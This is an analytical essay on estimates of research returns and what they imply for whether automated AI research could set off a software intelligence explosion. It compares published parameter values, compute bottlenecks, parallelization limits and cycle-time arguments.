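If 1,000 researchers add two units to total factor productivity (TFP) every year, its annual growth rate falls from 2% to 0.5% as TFP rises from 100 to 400. Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, so by their measure it falls by three quarters, although each researcher contributes as much as before. To keep it constant, the same 1,000 people would have to add eight units a year by the time TFP reached 400. Exponential growth can therefore get harder without the next unit of progress taking more work.

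In Jones's equation, β is 1 when constant research effort produces constant absolute gains. In the American data, the absolute gain per researcher fell about 14-fold, while proportional growth per researcher fell 41-fold. The difference arises because TFP tripled. For chips, measuring absolute gains turns the decline into an increase, since each researcher added nearly 200,000 times as many transistors per chip in 2014 as in 1971.

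Philippon's argument is hard to reconcile with the growth in research effort. If TFP rose by the same amount every year while effort grew exponentially, the only constant parameters that fit are a β of 1 and a λ of 0, which would mean the extra researchers achieved nothing. A λ of 0 is hard to believe, although Erdil and colleagues could not statistically reject it. Fort and colleagues add an indirect argument against linear growth in ideas. They find that a given percentage increase in a company's R&D is now associated with a larger percentage increase in its patents than it used to be.

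Additive growth counts against the claim that researchers have become less productive, but it also gives little support to the idea of an intelligence explosion. With β at 1, r equals λ, and duplication normally keeps λ at or below 1. If AI systems did all the research, progress would then be exponential at best, and slower with any duplication. This would apply to AI software only if it also improved by constant amounts when effort was constant. Nintil observes that some technologies improve linearly, others exponentially, and some even faster for a time.

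## Where models of automated AI research get their returns parameter

Most models of automated AI research use a value of r estimated from AI software itself, by comparing how fast the software has become more efficient with how fast the number of people improving it has grown. These models use neither citation data nor estimates for the wider economy. None of the models below takes r, or any other input, from a disruption index. Some models use Bloom and colleagues' estimates, but only those that cover computer chips or the whole economy as well as software.

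### Chess, computer vision and the first range for AI

An early estimate comes from chess programs, for which the data are unusually good. Ratings track how strong the programs are over time, and testers know how many rating points a faster computer adds, so researchers can express an improvement in the code as the speed-up that would have added the same number of points. In 2024 Erdil and colleagues estimated r for chess at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% interval from 0.53 to 1.12. Most of that interval lies below the threshold of 1. But chess programs are very different from the systems that might automate research.

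Forethought's March 2025 report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects Epoch AI's estimates of the returns parameter for other kinds of software. The central estimates are 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) for the training efficiency of image-recognition systems, 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing systems, 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, and 1.1 for linear programming. The image-recognition estimate measures research effort by the number of researchers in the field.

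Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI, but they adjust its r upward. Improvements in training combine with those made after training, such as fine-tuning or giving the model tools, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Efficiency figures also mostly exclude new capabilities, and counting these might double r again. As a rough check, they estimate r for algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. Their best guess is that r for AI software is between 1 and 4.

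That range describes a period when computing power grew quickly. When Eth and Davidson allow for fixed hardware, they lower it to between 0.5 and 2, a range whose geometric mean is 1. Tadepalli's table of published estimates lists only the higher range, but the lower one is more relevant because a software intelligence explosion by definition happens on fixed hardware.

### How 1.4 became 1.2

Davidson and Thomas Houlden used this reasoning to calculate a single number in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started from the image-recognition estimate and made five adjustments.

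| Reason for the adjustment | Multiplier | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value, for image recognition | – | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes more capable models possible | 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools add further gains | 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 0.56 | 1.7 |
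| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The evidence behind the multipliers varies. The first, 2, is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The multiplier of 0.56 is Epoch AI's estimate of how long image-recognition systems took to double in efficiency (9 months) divided by OpenAI's estimate (16 months), which used a method that held the level of performance fixed. The last multiplier is based on the assumptions that r falls steadily to zero as software improves by ten orders of magnitude, and that 30% of the fall will have happened by 2030.

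The adjustments largely cancel, so the final value of r is close to the starting one. But without the doubling for capabilities, r would be 0.6, and without the adjustment for new scales of hardware, it would be about 2.1. To reflect this uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden let r range from 0.4 to 3.6 (a third of 1.2 to three times 1.2), distributed uniformly on a log scale. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, which is the source of their roughly 60% chance that progress will accelerate. That figure comes from a judgement about the width of the range, not from a statistical test.

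They also define r slightly differently, multiplying λ/β by the importance of researchers relative to computing power, which they put at one half. Their central values are 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so λ/β is 2.4, but r is 1.2 when only the number of researchers grows.

At these values, progress hardly accelerates. Each doubling of software takes about 97% as long as the one before, and r falls with every doubling. If software can improve by eleven orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, r drops below 1 after a roughly 70-fold improvement, and progress then slows. Most of the speed in the central case comes from a separate assumption that software progress becomes eight times faster as soon as AI takes over the research. Forethought estimates a 57% chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten. These forecasts depend on the initial speedup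 and the distance to the limits as well as on r.

### Language models

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published separate estimates for language models in 2025, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. According to Tadepalli's table, their central value is 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09). The language-model estimate is the only one in the table whose range is entirely above 1.

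Counting papers by field leaves out ideas that come from other fields. For example, modern language models rely on residual connections, which let information bypass layers of a network and came from computer vision. The true r is higher than 1.89 if the research effort left out of the count grew more slowly than the number of papers on language, and lower if it grew faster.

Tadepalli's own estimate, from October 2026, uses staff numbers. Efficiency grew by 92% a year and the staff of leading AI companies by 86%, so r is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Both rates compound continuously, so efficiency rose about 2.5-fold each year and staff about 2.4-fold. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four trends, and the table shows the r that each would give by itself.

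| Efficiency trend | Weight | Yearly growth | r with staff growth of 86% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to run openly available models at a fixed score on a science exam | 1/2 | 117% | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train language models to a fixed level, 2012–2023 | 1/6 | 99% | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train image-recognition systems to a fixed level | 1/6 | 92% | 1.07 |
| Gains in training language models that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1/6 | 9% | 0.10 |
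| Weighted average | | 92% | 1.07 |

The first trend has the most weight because the computing needed to run a model determines how many automated researchers a fixed stock of computers can support. But Gundlach and colleagues estimated it in *The Price of Progress* (2025) from a small set of models over less than two years, and they had to infer the computing from prices. The last trend is at most a tenth as large as any of the others, for reasons that matter a great deal when hardware is fixed.

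The 95% interval for r, 0.45 to 2.52, does not fully reflect this disagreement, because Tadepalli calculates the spread from the uncertainty within each source, not from the differences between them. The resulting range for efficiency growth, 42% to 202% a year, leaves out the 9% estimate. If that estimate had a one-in-six chance of being the right measure, r would exceed 1 about as often as before, because the other three estimates average more than 92%. But most of the possible values would cluster around 1.3, with a smaller group around 0.1.

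#### A second condition

In Tadepalli's model, an r above 1 for efficiency is necessary for an explosion but not sufficient. AI can do only some research tasks at first, and humans have to do the rest. For an explosion, efficiency has to improve fast enough and AI has to take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Tasks that only humans can do hold back all the others, and without efficiency gains, automating more tasks spreads the same number of automated researchers more thinly.

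Tadepalli measures the second kind with time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In data from the evaluation organisation METR, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks vary in length as METR's longer test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that until then only humans could do. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to more computing power.

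Tadepalli defines capability returns as the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research doubles, and estimates them at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli draws all the inputs at random from their ranges, capability and efficiency returns both exceed 1 in 49% of draws. Only capability returns exceed 1 in 37% of draws, only efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in 7%.

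Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are meant to cover the published evidence and the model leaves out important parts of AI research. The model is more useful for showing how much the result depends on efficiency growth. Explosions occur in 0% of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

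#### The published values together

| Source | Software | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | AI software, growing hardware | – | 1–4 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | AI software, fixed hardware | – | 0.5–2 |
| Forethought, August 2025 | AI software, fixed hardware | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
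| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI software | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The central values cluster around 1, but they are not independent. Both Forethought reports start from Epoch AI's work on image recognition, which also supplies one of Tadepalli's four efficiency trends. Tadepalli also takes some staff data from Ho and Whitfill. An error in a shared dataset would therefore affect several rows.

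### Models based on research taste

The AI Futures Project relies less on a measured r. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, came with a forecast of how quickly AI would progress once it could do AI research. Forethought explains that this forecast depends mainly on how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI without AI's help. Davidson and Houlden's model puts the chance of an explosion faster than the forecast's median scenario at about 20%.

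The group replaced this forecast in late 2025 with the AI Futures Model. It extrapolates time horizons to predict when AI will do all of a company's coding, then models improvements in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The condition for an explosion resembles the comparison of λ with β. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of capabilities can take less time than the last, even with no further gains in coding or computing power. The forecasters took some of the inputs from data and guessed others.

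The update moved the median date for fully automated coding from 2027 or 2028 to about 2032. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, not from new evidence about long-run returns. The AI Futures Model and Tadepalli's model are hard to compare because Tadepalli counts superhuman research taste only as greater efficiency at a task that AI can already do.

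### Where the estimates for chips and the economy enter

Bloom and colleagues' numbers matter in the model by Davidson and colleagues, which adds hardware research, research in the rest of the economy and the production of goods. Growth becomes explosive if

f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI has automated: f_Y in producing goods, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in all other research. Each r is the returns parameter for the corresponding kind of research. The divisor 1−α, where α is capital's share of output, accounts for the extra capital that a more productive economy can build. Davidson and colleagues set r_H to 5 and r_A to 0.32, Bloom and colleagues' estimates for transistors and American total factor productivity.

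The condition adds the software and hardware feedback loops together. If AI automates only software research, f_S·r_S has to exceed 1, so even full automation is not enough unless r_S is above 1. If AI automates the same share of software and hardware research, that share only has to exceed 1/(r_S + r_H). With r_H at 5, the threshold is 17%, which implies that r_S is about 1. With the same r_S and r_H at 2.5, the threshold is 1/3.5, or about 29%.

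The table shows how the thresholds respond to each parameter. It takes r_S as 1 and r_A/(1−α) as about 0.5 in the first row.

| Assumption | Threshold for software and hardware research | Threshold for all four sectors |
|---|---|---|
| r_S = 1, r_H = 5, r_A = 0.32 | 17% | 13% |
| r_H halved to 2.5 | 29% | 20% |
| r_S halved to 0.5 | 18% | 14% |
| r_A doubled to 0.64 | 17% | 12% |
| r_A reduced to 0 | 17% | 14% |

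The estimate that people usually cite against an intelligence explosion, 0.32 for the whole economy, makes almost no difference here. Doubling it lowers the threshold for all sectors from about 13% to 12%, and removing it raises the threshold to 14%. The estimate for chips matters far more and makes an explosion easier. In this model, accepting both of Bloom and colleagues' figures therefore gives a stronger reason to expect an explosion than rejecting both.

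But r_H could be half as large if progress in chips were measured in a different unit. Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that uses the cost of computing power, which is closer to what an AI developer needs. It put r at about 7 for hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, though both may be somewhat too high. The value of 5 therefore does not depend only on counting transistors.

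In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. This follows from the condition, because software research contributes about 1 and 5% of the other three terms contributes about 0.3, which puts the total well above the threshold. They also find that bottlenecks do not change the result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

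In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use economy-wide estimates for a different purpose, to ask whether AI could bring about a century of technological progress within a decade and how much research effort this would take. Suppose that productivity would normally grow by 1.5% a year, and that λ is 1 and β is 3.1, which makes r 0.32. By a rough calculation, growing ten times as fast for a decade would take ten times today's research effort at the start and about a thousand times at the end. If λ is 0.5 and r is the same, it would take a hundred times today's effort at the start and about ten thousand times at the end.

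These numbers are large, but AI could supply the effort if companies keep building computers and improving their models. So MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument can hold even if r for the whole economy is well below 1.

### How fast AI software improves

The numerator of r for AI software is very uncertain. Ho's Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of the factor by which the computing needed to train a model to the same level falls each year. They range from 1.1 to 300. Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

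With staff growth of 86% a year, a twofold yearly gain in efficiency gives an r of 0.8, a tenfold gain 2.7 and a fiftyfold gain 4.5. Earlier estimates of r for language models assumed a threefold gain, and Ho argues that a tenfold gain should raise them several times over, but the increase is only about twofold, because r is a ratio of growth rates and the growth rate behind a tenfold gain is 2.1 times that behind a threefold gain. Ho is also unsure whether progress was already this fast before the recent boom in training methods for reasoning. If it sped up recently, combining the new rate with the slower growth of research effort in earlier years would overestimate r.

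The estimates vary so much because few companies publish how much compute they use, and because models soon reach the maximum score on any one test. A common method is to find models with similar scores and compare the compute used to train them, but this can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If training efficiency rose fivefold every month, it would rise more than 200-million-fold in a year.

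Statistical models avoid such extremes but need stronger assumptions. One of Ho's studies assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could change the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Companies may also train their models to do well on particular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. On the other hand, most estimates leave out much of the improvement from training after the initial phase, because there is little public data on it.

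Another problem is that Tadepalli's model requires data on the efficiency of running an AI model, but most long-run data concern the efficiency of training one. A company can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, so running and training efficiency may improve at different rates. In Tadepalli's data the rates happen to be close, at 117% and 99% a year.

### Who counts as a researcher

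The denominator, growth in research effort, is no easier to measure. Tadepalli's appendix mentions several rates for it, and the table divides the same efficiency growth of 92% by each.

| Measure of research effort | Yearly growth, continuously compounded | r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the AI sector | 21% | 4.4 |
| Company staff, if it doubles each year | 69% | 1.3 |
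| Staff of leading AI companies, Tadepalli's baseline | 86% | 1.07 |
| Staff and computing power for experiments, combined | 115% | 0.8 |

The right measure depends on who produces the improvements. If leading companies invent nearly everything they use, their own staff numbers are a reasonable measure. If they depend on published work from universities and other companies, effort across the sector matters more, and r could be several times higher. Staff numbers also include people in sales and administration. This doesn't affect the estimate if their share of staff stays constant, but rapid growth after a successful product could easily change that share.

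The periods do not match either. Tadepalli measures staff growth mostly since late 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, when companies hired unusually fast. Two of the efficiency trends cover 2012 to 2023. If research effort grew more slowly from 2012 to 2023, those trends should be divided by a smaller growth rate, making r higher. Recent hires may also take time to produce results, which would have the same effect.

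AI is starting to cause an error in the other direction. Tadepalli assumes that AI did only a small share of the research in the period the estimate covers. As AI does more of the research, total research effort grows faster than staff numbers, so an estimate of r that counts only staff will be too high.

### Experiments need computing power

Headcount also leaves out the computers that researchers use to test ideas. Ho and Whitfill combine the two, giving computing a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, and staff a weight of one third. This raises the growth of research effort to 115% because computing power has grown faster than staff. With Tadepalli's efficiency growth, r falls from 1.07 to 0.8.

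The correction is larger when hardware is fixed. If researchers have a weight of one third, doubling their number while computing stays constant multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. Progress then accelerates only if r/3 exceeds 1, which requires an r above 3. None of the central estimates for AI software is that high. Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models becomes 0.63, and the 0.8 from the combined measure becomes 0.27. Davidson and Houlden give researchers a weight of one half instead, which is one reason their r stays above 1.

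These calculations assume that extra researchers can partly make up for a shortage of computing. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, researchers can replace experiments well enough that fixed computing does not stop an explosion, and the ordinary threshold for r applies. If it is below 1, the lack of experiments eventually limits progress however many researchers there are.

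*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates this elasticity from how AI companies divided their spending as the prices of computing and labour changed. As Tadepalli reports, the result depends on how the paper measures computing. The elasticity is 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when the measure is all research computing, and −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when it is the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but the second estimate is within one standard error of zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace large experiments at all.

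The estimates differ because the price of computing fell each year, but the largest models grew so quickly that experiments at that scale became more expensive. The estimate of 2.58 is more relevant if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and the lower one is more relevant if ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones. The data cover only a few companies and required many guesses, so they cannot settle which is right.

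Even a strong bottleneck allows a large speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which the elasticity is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then make software progress about 30 times faster. The formula gives roughly this figure if researchers and computing start with equal weight. Progress could not accelerate forever, but a forecaster interested in the first year might care more about the 30-fold limit than about whether r is above 1.

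Forethought suggests several ways around the bottleneck. Better software reduces the computing each experiment needs, and automated researchers could design experiments more carefully, find mistakes before running them and stop them as soon as the result is clear. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing. But if companies try to keep up with ever larger models, more efficient experiments help less, because the experiments have to grow too.

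### Gains that depend on scale

The low figure of 9% in Tadepalli's efficiency data comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. They found that many gains grow with the amount of computing used for training. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched the performance of the design it replaced with 6.3 times less computing at 10^15 calculations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16.

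Suppose a company invents the transformer and then does no more research, but trains its models with 30 times as much computing. Its measured software efficiency rises from 6.3 to 26 times that of the old design, a fourfold improvement. Crediting the full 26-fold gain to researchers makes the estimate of r too high, because part of the gain came from the extra computing.

Gundlach and colleagues account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which is about 80% a year. Most of it came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. With staff growth of 86%, r is 0.93 for the full gain and 0.10 for the scale-independent part.

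Neither number is quite right for an explosion on fixed hardware. The higher one includes growth that would stop when computing stopped growing. The lower one leaves out the discovery of new methods like the transformer, which would bring large gains immediately if the available computers were already powerful. To separate these effects, researchers would have to measure how often people discover such methods and how much each one helps at a fixed scale. The existing experiments are also small. They used at most 10^18 calculations, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to 10^23.

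Better data may explain more of the measured progress than better algorithms do. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one and kept 97% of its performance with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. If much of the measured progress comes from copying larger models, it may not continue when hardware is fixed and companies cannot train larger ones. But if AI can produce better training data by itself, the returns could stay high. Given this, Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely, though still possible.

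Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would help more than further analysis of the same records. For example, a company could randomly assign researchers different amounts of computing power and compare how much they improve its software. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* also describes the present data and models as poor, but argues that such tests probably won't settle the question soon. Experiments in the next year or two would probably use AI that cannot yet do all the research. Returns could diminish for that reason alone, even if AI that could do all of it would set off an explosion.

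## Whether returns measured on human researchers apply to AI researchers

The estimates of r so far come from research done by people, with at most some help from machines. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion apply them to research done by AI systems. This is reasonable if the measured returns reflect the subject matter, which is the same whoever studies it, but less so if they reflect how people learn and work together.

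### The case for transfer

Research productivity has fallen so widely that AI research would be an odd exception. Economists have found declines in research on chips, crops and medicines, and among companies in the United States, Germany and China. AI software seems to follow the same pattern, since even an r of 1.89, the highest central estimate for language models, implies a β of about 0.5 if λ is 1.

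In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses this pattern to argue that self-improving AI will not go through a long period of accelerating growth and end up orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The first fish caught are near the surface and bite readily, but the rest are warier and live deeper, so each catch takes longer. Drug companies, for example, won approval for more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s.

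Thorstad accepts that AI systems may have better memories and learn faster than people, but calls fishing-out "a feature of problems, not agents". Any sensible researcher makes the easy discoveries first, so the later ones are harder for everyone, however capable. Even a mild decline in research productivity becomes severe when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

This is a good reason to expect β to be above 0 for AI researchers too. But the workforce also grows exponentially. In the earlier example with an r of 1.5, the tenth doubling of software takes 64 times as much research as the first. By then 512 times as many AI researchers are available, so the tenth doubling takes an eighth as long as the first. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for the singularity hypothesis already allow for diminishing returns, so the fishing analogy alone isn't enough to tell whether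 progress would accelerate or fizzle out.

Thorstad has other reasons for doubt. One is that bottlenecks limit speedups. If nine tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Another is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other tasks. Ord shows how much the second point depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

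Thorstad also warns against extending a fast trend too far. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which world population would become infinite by 2026. The model matched growth at the time, but growth later slowed. The warning applies to forecasts that AI will improve by many orders of magnitude, but much less to forecasts of a year or two of very fast progress. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder short advances beyond current knowledge.

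### Causes that belong to human researchers

Thorstad allows one partial exception, for the difficulty of mastering a growing stock of knowledge. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) described this "burden of knowledge" in 2009. As knowledge in a field grows, newcomers take longer to reach its frontier. They can specialise more narrowly, but then covering the same knowledge requires a larger team, which spends more time on coordination. Research productivity can therefore fall even if the remaining discoveries are no harder than the earlier ones.

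Estimates of β include the effect of researchers spending a growing share of their time learning what others have found. Suppose this share rose from 20% to 40%. The time left for new work would fall by a quarter, from 80% to 60%. If the technology doubled twice over the same period, the lost time alone would add about 0.2 to β. A measured β of 1.1 would then consist of 0.9 from problems getting harder and 0.2 from the extra time spent learning. With λ at 1, r would be 0.91 for human researchers and 1.11 for researchers whose learning time did not grow.

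AI systems avoid much of this burden because they can be copied. A company trains a model once, and every copy starts with everything the model learned. Copying also prevents the decline in average ability that may occur when more people become researchers.

AI researchers still have to keep up with new findings. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which five AI agents worked in parallel to reduce faults such as deception in small language models. Before they started, four other agents surveyed the literature. With the survey, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, compared with 20.7% without it. This compares only one run of each kind, but it suggests that agents also benefit from knowing earlier work. However, all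 five agents could use the same survey, while every human researcher has to do the reading.

It is unclear how much of the measured β would disappear. For the economy as a whole, human causes would have to explain a 14-fold fall in research productivity to bring r up to 1, and training and coordination probably can't explain a fall that large. Most estimates for AI software cover about a decade or less, which is too short for the burden of knowledge to have grown much. The correction is therefore likely to be small, but many of these estimates put r close enough to 1 for a small correction to matter.

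Coordination mainly affects λ, and AI agents could coordinate better or worse than people. They can share code and experiment logs without months of onboarding, and they don't leave to start a competitor. But copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy shared one basic approach, as did 95% of those for reducing power seeking. This didn't clearly hurt the results, since scores kept improving while the variety of ideas declined slightly. Still, a thousand copies might explore far fewer approaches than a thousand people with different training.

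### How much parallel work research can absorb

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that data on human research are missing a parameter. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. Jones's equation with a constant λ implies that enough engineers could do it in that time.

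Trammell therefore assumes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or "parallelization technology", which is whatever lets people or machines divide up research and combine the results. One example would be an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once. Another is software that lets AI agents work as a team.

At any moment, this technology sets a ceiling on how many researchers a field can use. Trammell thinks the number of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, the ceiling had no effect on past growth, and nobody can infer from past growth how high it is or how fast it rises. This uncertainty would not matter if research effort continued to grow by a few per cent a year, but it matters a great deal if automation multiplies the number of researchers by a thousand.

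Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard model still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

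The table applies these cases to the earlier example, in which r is 1.5 and λ is 1. Each doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers and multiplies the research needed for the next doubling by 1.59. To keep the example simple, the ceiling limits progress from the start in the second and third rows.

| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of software | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
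|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 30 days | 12 days | 4 days |
| 1.8 times | 30 days | 18 days | 10 days |
| 1.59 times | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |

The value of r is the same in every row, so an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict an explosion. An r below 1 still rules one out, because the ceiling can only slow progress. Trammell's argument therefore weakens only the evidence for an explosion.

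There are two reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. First, some steps in an experiment have to happen in order, so more computers allow more experiments at once but do not shorten each one. Second, researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell expects the switch from people to AI to raise this second limit a lot, but only once. After that, raising it further is a research problem.

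The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a system in which a single agent keeps improving a piece of code along one path. He wants the next version to imitate a whole research community instead of one PhD student (Fortune, 2026). Chen and colleagues' agents closed 23.3% of the gap on sycophancy when they shared their results on a forum and 17.1% without it, again in a single run of each kind. Even five agents seem to achieve noticeably more when they can read each other's findings.

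Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. At some group size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Researchers could then give the agents better coordination tools and see how far that point moves. Because every group would have the same starting point and time limit, the experiment would separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of the problem. Historical data can hardly separate the two, because effort and technology rose together.

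### Growth equations and the length of a cycle

Ord also questions the assumption that the exponents in Jones's equation are constant. In the counterexample dA/dt = A·log A, growth keeps accelerating but A stays finite. This could describe a population of A researchers in which each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of the population. When A rises from 10 to 10,000, the growth rate quadruples, whereas it would increase tenfold in the example with an r of 1.5.

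Measurements over a limited range may not distinguish the two equations. When A is about 20, a 1% increase in A raises the speed of progress by 1.33% under both. The value 1.33 is Ord's r, or 1 + λ − β in Jones's model. Two forecasters could both measure r correctly and still disagree about whether the equation leads to infinity. Ord concludes that an r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 is some evidence against one, but that neither is conclusive.

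How long each cycle of improvement takes also matters. In Jones's equation, every improvement immediately adds to the research workforce, but in practice a developer has to find the improvement, build it into a new system and deploy that system. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. It may be seconds for changes to the tools around a model, months for a better training method and decades for a new way of making chips.

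If the generation time has a minimum, A cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the gains from each cycle, because only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. For A to become infinite, the cycles must shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit. For example, if the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all finish within a year.

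The table compares two versions of the example with an r of 1.5. In one, improvements reach the AI researchers immediately, while in the other the developer upgrades the researchers every 30 days.

| Day | Software level, immediate upgrades | Software level, upgrades every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 90 | 18 | 6.2 |
| 120 | 187 | 14 |
| 150 | infinite since about day 145 | 41 |
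| 180 | – | 154 |

With monthly upgrades, growth still accelerates, from 1.7-fold in the first month to 3.8-fold in the sixth. But by day 120, software is at less than a tenth of the level it reaches with immediate upgrades. No estimate of r from human research includes this delay, because human researchers don't wait for upgrades.

Ord thinks growth during an explosion might accelerate while developers shortened the cycle, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they could shorten it no further, and finally level off as AI approached some limit. Chen and colleagues expect cycles to get longer in at least one area. Their agents could test a method in about half an hour, but some of the more serious faults may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, and research on those faults would need much longer experiments.

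Even without acceleration, the effects could be large. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

### What AI-produced research showed in 2026

In 2026 AI systems began to produce important research results themselves, most strikingly in mathematics. The pseudonymous djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians resolved between 1992 and 2025, when the record for a single year was four. An internal version of Claude contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

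These results count against a simple reading of the fishing analogy, because a problem's difficulty depends partly on who is trying to solve it. Mathematicians had worked on some of the problems for generations. They had mostly run out of problems that people could solve with the time and methods they had, but someone who looked only at the pace of their work might have concluded that the field had almost run out of solvable problems.

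But the burst does not show that returns will stay high. A new kind of researcher starts with a backlog of problems that were slightly too hard for the old kind, and can solve many of them quickly. In Jones's equation, this is a jump in research effort R or in the constant δ. The parameter β describes how fast progress then slows as the technology advances.

Suppose a technology improves by 1% a month until AI multiplies research effort by 30 and keeps it there, and that λ is 1. The table shows the technology's level after the jump in research effort, relative to its level just before.

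| β | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 3.6 | 21 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 2.1 | 3.9 |

After one month, the three cases are almost the same, although β is four times as high in the last row as in the first. With real data, they would be very hard to tell apart so early. After two years, the difference is obvious. To estimate β, a researcher would have to follow progress well beyond the initial burst and know how research effort changed over that time.

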